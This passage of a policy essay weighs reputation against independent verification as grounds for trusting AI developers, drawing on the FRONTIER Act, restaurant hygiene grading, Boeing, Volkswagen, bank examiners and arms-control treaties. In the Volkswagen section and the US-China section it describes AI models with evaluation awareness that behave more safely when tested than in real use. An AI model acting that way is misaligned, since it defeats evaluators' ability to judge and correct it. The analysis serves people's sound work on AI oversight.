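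Government evaluators do not need to win clients, but they may still need a developer's cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before release. According to ITPro, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it, the first time the company had left the institute out. A government can solve this by requiring access by law. But it may have its own reasons to prefer a reassuring result, such as wanting to use the model or stay ahead of another country.

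### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, combines several of these ideas. The representatives who introduced it include Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license competing "independent verification organisations" to judge whether developers adequately reduce that risk. According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped to draft the bill, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's work proved inadequate in practice.

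Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that this would give AI the kind of independent institutions other high-risk industries already have. Freedman runs Fathom. They point out that the public learned of the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that insurers can't easily price catastrophic risk without an outside assessment they trust. They also note that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. That is true, but Enron paid its auditor and received clean audits for years.

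Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Competition could make this worse if developers choose their own verifiers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 licensed testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency, but a verifier would lose its licence only after somebody discovered that it had been too lenient. For a catastrophic risk, that could be too late, so the government would need to recheck verifiers' work even when nothing seemed wrong.

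The bill would also replace state laws on frontier safety in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office. That would make it harder for those states to correct a lenient federal system. OpenAI supports the bill's provision on verifiers, and Anthropic drafted a variation on the bill that thezvi considers stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Both companies also backed two laws that California has passed, one setting up a framework for verification organisations and the other a registry of AI auditors.

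In mid-September, the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a vote in December. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 5. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

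## How far the comparison with firms holds

The FRONTIER Act would give AI the kind of licensed inspectors that other industries already have. In most of those industries, firms face both inspection and pressure to protect their reputations, so it is hard to tell which keeps them careful. Los Angeles restaurants were an exception for years, because county officials inspected their kitchens but customers almost never saw the results.

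### Kitchens before and after grade cards

Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, taking off 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for signs of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty toilet. Before 1998, a low score had almost no consequences for a restaurant. There were no fines, and inspectors closed a restaurant only in extreme cases, such as after a fire or two consecutive scores below 60. In November 1997, a television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later, the county voted to give every restaurant a card for its window, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s.

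Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), estimated that the hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

Even before the grade cards, about a quarter of restaurants were clean enough for an A. Jin and Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), used 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants to test whether reputation was the reason. If it was, chains should have been cleaner than independent restaurants, since a customer who gets sick at one branch may avoid them all. Before the cards, chains scored 3.7 points higher than similar independents in the same city. Branches run by franchisees, who bear only part of the damage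 they do to the chain's name, scored slightly lower than branches the chain owned. At Burger King this gap was almost 5 points, and it disappeared after the cards were introduced. But at McDonald's, the franchised branches were already slightly cleaner before the cards.

Jin and Leslie calculate that reputation improved hygiene at chains about 70% as much as the grade cards improved it at independents. That is a large effect, but only 11% of restaurants belonged to chains. Even chain-owned branches averaged 83 before the cards and 93 afterwards, and an 83 would have been a B. A change in the scoring rules in mid-1997 probably explains part of that rise.

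Reputation should also work better where customers keep coming back. Jin and Leslie's direct measures of repeat custom gave mixed results, and several were the opposite of what this predicts. For instance, areas with more hotel workers, and presumably more tourists, had cleaner kitchens. Their better evidence is that the ranking of areas by hygiene was stable for two years and then changed sharply when the cards were introduced. This suggests that customers had known more about their restaurants in some areas than in others, but it doesn't show that repeat visits were the reason.

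### The dispute over food poisoning

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputes the health effect. A huge salmonella outbreak, mostly from contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California a few years earlier and was fading when Los Angeles introduced the cards. Orange County had no grade cards, yet its rate of salmonella infections fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the 2003 method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found an apparent effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

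In a reply of the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) report that admissions in Los Angeles still fell relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak seems the simpler explanation, because the cards' effect on neighbouring counties does not easily explain why Orange County improved more than Los Angeles did.

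Ho and colleagues did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. But the 2003 study had used the hospital figures to rule out the possibility that scores rose because inspectors became more lenient once a B could hurt a business. Without the health effect, that explanation is harder to dismiss. Lenient marking near the top of the scale might also explain some of the narrowing between Burger King's branches. The evidence that reputation helped chains before the cards is less open to this doubt, because inspectors then had little reason to be lenient.

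A frontier developer is more like a chain than an independent restaurant. One scandal can damage everything it sells under the same name, so it should have a stronger reason to be careful. But a business that builds a product on a developer's model is more like a franchisee, because the developer gets part of the blame if the business uses the model carelessly.

Restaurants also offer some evidence on whether publication has to be compulsory. Some cities in Los Angeles County at first let restaurants decide whether to display their cards, and scores there rose almost as much as where display was required, though owners may have expected it to become compulsory. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted a voluntary system in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58% of later inspections there led to a posted grade, and that among A restaurants, the better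 ones were less likely than the weaker ones to post theirs. If some of the best firms stay silent, outsiders can't infer from a developer's silence that it did badly.

### How Boeing's record weakened the checks on it

A good reputation can also make inspection less strict. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve each new type of airliner, lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen staff oversaw them. The FAA could not easily hire that many specialists, and Boeing's earlier 737s had an excellent safety record.

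The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far, although it still relied on one sensor at a time. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not know about the extension, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

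In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. In 2020, a US House committee reported on an internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who checked work on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. Their conflict of interest was like that of Gujarat's auditors but more extreme, because they worked for the company they were checking.

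Boeing's record was good evidence about the older 737s but weak evidence about a new system that the company changed late in development. AI developers' records have the same weakness, since they come mostly from models less capable than the next one. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, at a direct cost to Boeing of about $20 billion, but this punishment came only after passengers had died. Airlines also had only one other large supplier, Airbus, which had a backlog of several years.

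Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test the models, and the government could block or reverse a release. This would be a big improvement on voluntary checks. But the FAA had the power to block Boeing's 737 MAX and approved it anyway, partly because it depended on Boeing's staff for expertise. An AI regulator would be under similar pressure to delegate, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

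### Volkswagen's cars and the road test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because the company had programmed them to cheat. Starting with 2009 models in the United States, software recognised laboratory tests from signals such as speed and steering-wheel position, ran the pollution controls fully during the tests, and cut them back on the road. An AI model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested, could similarly behave more safely in tests than in use, even if nobody at the developer intended it.

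Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring cars on ordinary roads. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the instruments or the roads for the Volkswagens' results.

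Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical excuses and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. Measurements had revealed the problem, but Volkswagen admitted the cause only when it risked losing sales. By then, about 11 million cars worldwide had the software responsible, and the scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

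Evaluators can copy part of this method by studying what models do in real use instead of in tests. But the West Virginia researchers could get the cars without Volkswagen's help, while most records of how people use a model belong to its developer. The cars also polluted too much on nearly every trip, whereas a model's worst behaviour may be too rare to appear in a sample of conversations.

### What bank examiners have that embedded evaluators lack

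Developers usually defend embedded evaluators by comparing them with the government examiners who work inside large banks. Clubic explains that Anthropic argues a big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
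|---|---|---|
| Why the company lets them in | The law requires it | Anthropic agreed to it |
| What they can see | All of the bank's affairs; they can question its officers under oath | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with a few exceptions |
| What happens if the company obstructs them | Obstruction can be a crime | Mainly bad publicity |
| What they can order | Changes to the business or its management | Nothing |
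| What the public learns | Little, because most findings are confidential | METR's findings, with limited redactions |

Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks AI evaluators are fundamentally different from bank examiners because they lack the examiners' powers. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC article, reports her explanation that examiners can tell a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out its managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Hill says that if an AI company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

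That description fits METR's arrangement only in part, since Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. A published finding can put pressure on a company that an examiner's confidential letter would not. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, says in the same article that evaluators have no veto but can force a company to make an informed decision. This helps if the company did not know about a risk, but does little if it knew and wanted to go ahead anyway.

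Legal powers also don't help if regulators hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. Hill accepts that examiners have missed major failures and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks. Hill also points out that constant supervision is expensive, which favours large firms over small rivals.

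Embedded evaluators are short of staff as well as power. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but the team has to rely mostly on its own six members as a result.

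Inspectors can become less effective when they stay in one place for a long time, even if nobody corrupts them. Jin and Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning ones. The best explanation was that restaurants had learned what their usual inspector cared about, and that inspectors paid closer attention on their first visit. Embedded evaluators need time to learn how a developer works, so replacing them every few months would be wasteful. A developer could instead occasionally bring in a second team to review the same evidence.

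### Seven differences between AI developers and other firms

Restaurant inspectors work from a list of deductions, and bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. AI has few settled standards of this kind. Brundage and colleagues say that even the standards for developers' work with outside assessors are at an early stage, so developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic accepts that the rules on evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled. This mainly weakens verification, because a developer can dispute what its evaluator should have asked for. It also weakens reputation a little, because customers struggle to compare developers judged in different ways.

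The second difference is that outsiders can measure a car's exhaust with the right instrument, but no instrument can show them whether a model has harmful aims. This weakens both reputation and verification, since neither customers nor inspectors can be sure what a model's aims are. AI is easier to test in one respect, because an evaluator can run identical copies of a model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, which nobody can do with a bank.

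Catastrophic failures are also much rarer in AI than failures in most other industries. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result when some kind of harm falls by 20%, a study would need about 350 cases from before the change, even if the cases were independent. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year. Ho and colleagues considered using food-poisoning admissions to judge a trial of grade cards around Seattle, but found the figures too erratic to show a 20% effect reliably. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, which badly weakens reputation as a ground for trust. Verification suffers less, because evaluators can study smaller incidents and run experiments, but they can't check their predictions against real catastrophes.

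Liability normally makes a firm pay for harm whether or not its customers notice, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion faced a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, but the developer would expect to lose at most $1 billion. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the risk, although the benefit to everyone else would far exceed that cost.

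Insurers can partly make up for this by inspecting what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has done so since the 1860s, when boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn which ones were dangerous. Some insurers now want permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly. Weak liability leaves a developer with less to lose from a catastrophe, which weakens the incentive that reputation is supposed to provide. Without insurers, verifiers also lose customers who would pay for accurate bad news because their own money is at stake.

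AI products change much faster than aircraft. Boeing announced the MAX in 2011, and it first carried passengers in 2017. OpenAI shelved one model in September 2026 and released its successor in November. METR's October review of Anthropic covered the risk as of July, so its conclusion was about three months old when it appeared. Fast change weakens both grounds for trust, because a good record and a good audit each describe a product that the developer may soon replace. Embedded evaluators should help, since they can examine a model during training.

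The small number of frontier developers is the one difference that may help verification. Los Angeles County had to inspect more than 20,000 restaurants, but a government could place a full team inside every frontier developer. But evaluators also have few potential clients, so annoying one is riskier. The small number clearly makes reputation a weaker ground for trust, because customers who lose faith in one developer have few others to turn to. A government may also hesitate to punish a company that its economy or armed forces depend on.

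Finally, reputation is a weaker check on firms that harm people other than their customers. A dirty restaurant mostly harms the people who eat there, but Volkswagen's diesels polluted the air for everyone, and their owners had little reason to complain about a car that drove well. AI is closer to the diesels, since a catastrophe could harm billions of people who never chose the developer. Most of them have no purchases to withhold, though this does not make the developer any harder to inspect.

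## How far the comparison with states holds

A customer harmed by a developer's false claim can sue, and a government can fine the developer or shut it down. No authority has the same power over states. The United Nations Security Council comes closest, but each of its five permanent members can veto action against itself. States therefore judge each other's promises mostly by reputation and by what they can check. The comparison applies directly to a worldwide slowdown in AI, which would require the United States and China to believe each other.

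### Whether states have reputations

President Truman justified fighting in Korea by arguing that doing nothing would invite aggression elsewhere. Schelling developed this idea into a theory, in which a state that backs down in one place will face bolder challenges in others.

Two political scientists later disputed this. Jonathan Mercer argued in the 1990s that leaders attribute an adversary's behaviour to its character when it stands firm, but to its circumstances when it backs down, so a state can gain a reputation among its enemies for toughness but not for weakness. Daryl Press studied German leaders in the 1930s and American leaders in the Cold War, and found no evidence that they predicted what opponents would do from whether those opponents had backed down before. Instead, they considered the opponents' military power and what was at stake.

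Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that Press was looking in the wrong place. A state's record affects what others think it cares about, and they usually form that opinion before a crisis begins. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over a colony and not fight for it. A historian who read only the papers from the crisis itself would find Argentines saying that Britain didn't value the islands, with no mention of Suez. (The foreign minister was wrong, so a record can influence people without being a good guide.)

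Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their view on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. A country got a bad mark if it gave in without using force, and the mark faded to zero over ten years. They controlled for military strength, alliances, geography and how many disputes each country usually got into. A country that had given in the year before was still more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not given in for ten years. Countries that were not part of the original dispute reacted too, though less strongly.

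This is a correlation, and countries that give in may have some weakness that their neighbours can see but the data don't include. The effect also appeared when the researchers compared the same pair of countries at different times, which rules out permanent weaknesses as the explanation but not temporary ones. On balance, Press's claim that records don't matter looks too strong.

But a country's record mattered mostly in disputes over the same issue. A country that had given in over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face another territorial challenge the following year. Giving in over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

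A reputation for being willing to fight also differs from a reputation for keeping promises, which is closer to what a safety claim needs. Downs and Jones argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that states mostly break treaties when keeping them suddenly becomes much more burdensome. A breach should therefore lower confidence only in agreements that are subject to the same kind of burden and that the state values no more than the one it broke. They compare this to a teenager who fails to build a website he promised. A neighbour who has known him for years will stop trusting him with programming but still let him look after the house. Downs and Jones found virtually no examples of a state losing its reputation in every other field after breaking an agreement in one, such as the environment.

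For AI developers, this means that publishing every risk report on time shows very little about whether a company would pause, because a pause costs so much more. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause should lower confidence in its other promises that competition could make expensive to keep. The withdrawal is weaker evidence about whether the company will report incidents honestly.

### Four treaties and how their violations came to light

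If reputation only supports some of a state's promises, inspection might support the rest. Arms control offers examples with and without it.

| Treaty | What inspectors could check | Known or alleged violation | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | Nothing | Secret Soviet weapons programme | Defectors, from 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Declared sites, and any other site if a member asks | Syria's use of sarin and chlorine | Investigations after the attacks |
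| INF Treaty, in force 1988 | Listed missile sites and one factory in each country, until 2001 | Russian cruise missile | US intelligence |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, before 1991 | Mainly nuclear material that a country had declared | Iraq's secret bomb programme | Inspections after Iraq lost the Gulf War |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists who heard them present their evidence in 1988 found the story plausible. The following year a senior Soviet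 biologist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

By July 2023, the Chemical Weapons Convention's permanent inspectorate had confirmed that members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. That is a major achievement, but it covers only what members declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017. Inspectors certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, and six months later somebody poisoned a former spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Russian-developed nerve agent. Britain blames Russia, which denies it. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory,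 and the other member has no right to refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), no member has ever requested one.

The INF Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

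Iraq had accepted international nuclear inspections for years before the Gulf War. Inspectors visited its main research centre about twice a year and accounted for the uranium Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich other uranium for a bomb, partly in uninspected buildings at the same centre. The discovery of this work led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors ask about a wider range of activities, sample surfaces for traces of undeclared work, and visit more places at short notice. Each country decides whether to accept the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

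Routine inspectors did not catch the cheating in any of these four cases, though they have caught it elsewhere. In 1992, for example, they found that North Korea's plutonium samples didn't match its account of how it had made the plutonium. But a government that wants to cheat will usually do it where inspectors don't go, so routine inspections may have prevented cheating at declared sites even when they found none. AI evaluators can similarly miss problems if the developer chooses what they examine. Even an honest developer can leave something out, as Anthropic did with the transcripts that contained its fourth break-in.

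Governments agree to inspections more readily where inspections are easy, so the table can't be read as an experiment on whether inspection works. A missile factory is easy to inspect because it is large and makes few other things, whereas a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Even if the biological treaty had provided for inspectors, the Soviet Union might still have cheated easily. Undiscovered violations also can't be counted, and there may be more of them under the treaties with the weakest checks.

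Iraq provides the best evidence that access matters, because the agency that had missed the programme before the war uncovered much of it afterwards, once it had more access. But the inspectors also had tips from a defector and foreign intelligence, and Iraq had just lost the war.

### How much a state can afford to show

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom accept inspection, despite the high cost of arms races, because inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it helps an enemy defeat it.

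In their model, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. In any period, a secret effort costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding, which brings a gain of G. If it hasn't succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. A state that cheats loses S, its reward for keeping the deal, if it is caught or if it succeeds, since everyone then learns about its new weapons. Ignoring a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay if

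(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring needs about a 39% chance of detecting it, and this rises to 94% if the chance of success is 20%. The faster a state can get a decisive weapon, the more closely others have to watch it. This is worrying for AI, because AI that speeds up AI research would have the same effect as raising λ.

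Closer monitoring also reveals other secrets, which sets an upper limit on τ. If any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this danger, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

The most striking case is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that guarded him. That agency had also hidden the weapons programmes, so the inspectors had good reason to go there. But the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide,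 and the United States invaded in 2003.

The INF Treaty talks went better. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final arrangement used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that the sensor might miss some cheating, but they thought it would catch enough.

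Sometimes states can only agree to ban what they can observe from a distance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of inspections allowed each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets would allow three. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect without inspections, but did not ban underground tests.

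Coe and Vaynman chose their cases and had to infer leaders' motives from documents, so they can't show how often this trade-off was decisive. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. But the trade-off explains why two states that both want a deal and intend to keep it might still fail to agree.

### Secrets inside an AI company

A developer has the same problem when an evaluator asks to see how it trains its models. The trade-off is worst for claims about misalignment, because the evidence that would show whether training encourages a model to deceive people is in the same place as the methods that rivals would most like to copy. An evaluator can much more easily check what share of conversations a safety filter screened, since they can count those conversations without learning how the model works.

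The Iraqi case is a reason not to assume that a developer that restricts access has something terrible to hide. It may just be protecting its research. But outsiders still learn less when a developer restricts access, so they should be less confident in its claims, whatever its reasons.

Developers could copy the factory sensor by letting evaluators run tests on the company's computers and take away only the results. The other danger is theft of the model, since each evaluator's laptop gives thieves another way in. The added risk may be small. If 600 employees already have similar access, and evaluators are as careful as they are, adding six evaluators raises the risk from insiders by about 1%.

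A company is also easier to check than a state because a government can make inspection a condition of doing business, whereas the states in Coe and Vaynman's model accept only deals that leave them better off. Courts can order a company to hand over its files and can limit who sees them. If an evaluator leaks a secret, the company can sue, but no court could stop the CIA from using inspection teams to spy on Iraq. The danger is also smaller for a developer, which might lose its lead over a rival, than it was for Saddam, who could have lost his life.

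Employees of AI developers can also leave and speak publicly. Pasechnik had to flee his country to reveal the Soviet programme, while Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his complaints on X. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Speaking up can still hurt employees, as it presumably did the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, but it is far easier for them than it was for Soviet scientists.

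These advantages mostly apply within a single country. An American court can't easily make a Chinese developer open its files, and a Chinese court would have the same trouble with OpenAI.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could believe each other

On September 25, 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese statement from the next day that uses nearly the same words. Before a November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

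The reported US-China agreement on military AI is, for now, about as credible as a company's public pledge. After the summit, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The governments also haven't defined which decisions it covers.

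Neither country can rely much on its reputation here. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Security firms saw fewer such attacks for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. By Downs and Jones's reasoning, this history is more relevant to a promise not to steal AI models, where the temptations would be similar, than to a promise to report accidents. Mercer's theory also suggests that if China slowed its AI development, Americans might attribute this to its shortage of advanced chips rather than its good faith.

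Some Chinese experts think the two countries should cooperate without waiting to trust each other. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the usual plan of building trust first has the order wrong, since Cold War arms control relied on satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections. Dong wants outside groups to run tests that others can repeat, and developers to keep tamper-evident records of what their models did. Cryptography could also prove some facts about a model without revealing the model itself.

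Dong also explains why each side dismisses what the other now offers. Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as serving those companies, while Washington finds little reassurance in a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check. Both complaints are reasonable, and jointly designed tests would partly address them. But Dong accepts that the countries would still argue over where to set the limits, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The Cold War example is also an imperfect guide because satellites let each side observe the other without permission, but they can't observe how a model behaves.

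The last step in the plan Amodei published in September is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later add a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei considers a complete global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

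Amodei also thinks that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Salib's first point seems hard to dispute, since better verification can show each side that the other is keeping a deal but can't make either side want a deal with bad terms.

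### Finding the chips and seeing what they do

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors need to confirm that a country has accurately described the computing it declares and isn't doing more in secret.

For declared data centres, they describe three technical methods: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The readings could show whether a data centre had done more work than its owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, an approach similar to the INF Treaty's use of a sensor at the factory gate.

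None of these methods is ready for use against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary spying are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical inspections can often replace missing technology, but this brings back the problem of how much inspectors would see.

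Secret data centres are a different problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could track new chips fairly well, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a government could do better. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

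Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. The largest data centres can also be counted, but their use is harder to verify, as with aircraft factories, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a banned model the next.

Research is even harder to police. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. That is less than a thousandth of what satellites can reliably find. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. Scher lists 28 ways to monitor research, including rewards for whistleblowers, and stresses that some are not ready. Human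 whistleblowers will also be less useful if AI systems do most of the research.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that governments could introduce in about a year to confirm where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter in which AI company staff called for tools to verify a slowdown. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear history to argue for starting the technical work on verification even while a deal looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

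Even good verification tools would give the two governments only part of the information they need. Baker and colleagues warn that checking whether a country has followed a technical rule is different from checking whether the rule makes anyone safer. Inspectors might confirm that China had trained a model with less computing power than the permitted limit, and still be unable to tell Washington whether the model was misaligned.

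## Whether checking replaces trust or depends on it

Inspectors can reveal that a developer broke a rule, but the threat of inspection changes the developer's behaviour only if exposure would hurt the developer. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, drawn from her BBC lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that every safeguard against betrayal ultimately rests on trust, because no guarantee is complete. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a good check can reduce the need for trust, and whether checking itself does damage.

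### What audits and reputation add to each other

A developer that gains g from a lie, and would lose future profits worth V if outsiders discovered it, does better by being honest when the chance of discovery times V is at least g. Suppose outsiders can discover the lie only through an audit. If the audit takes place with probability q and has hit rate h, honesty pays when

qhV ≥ g

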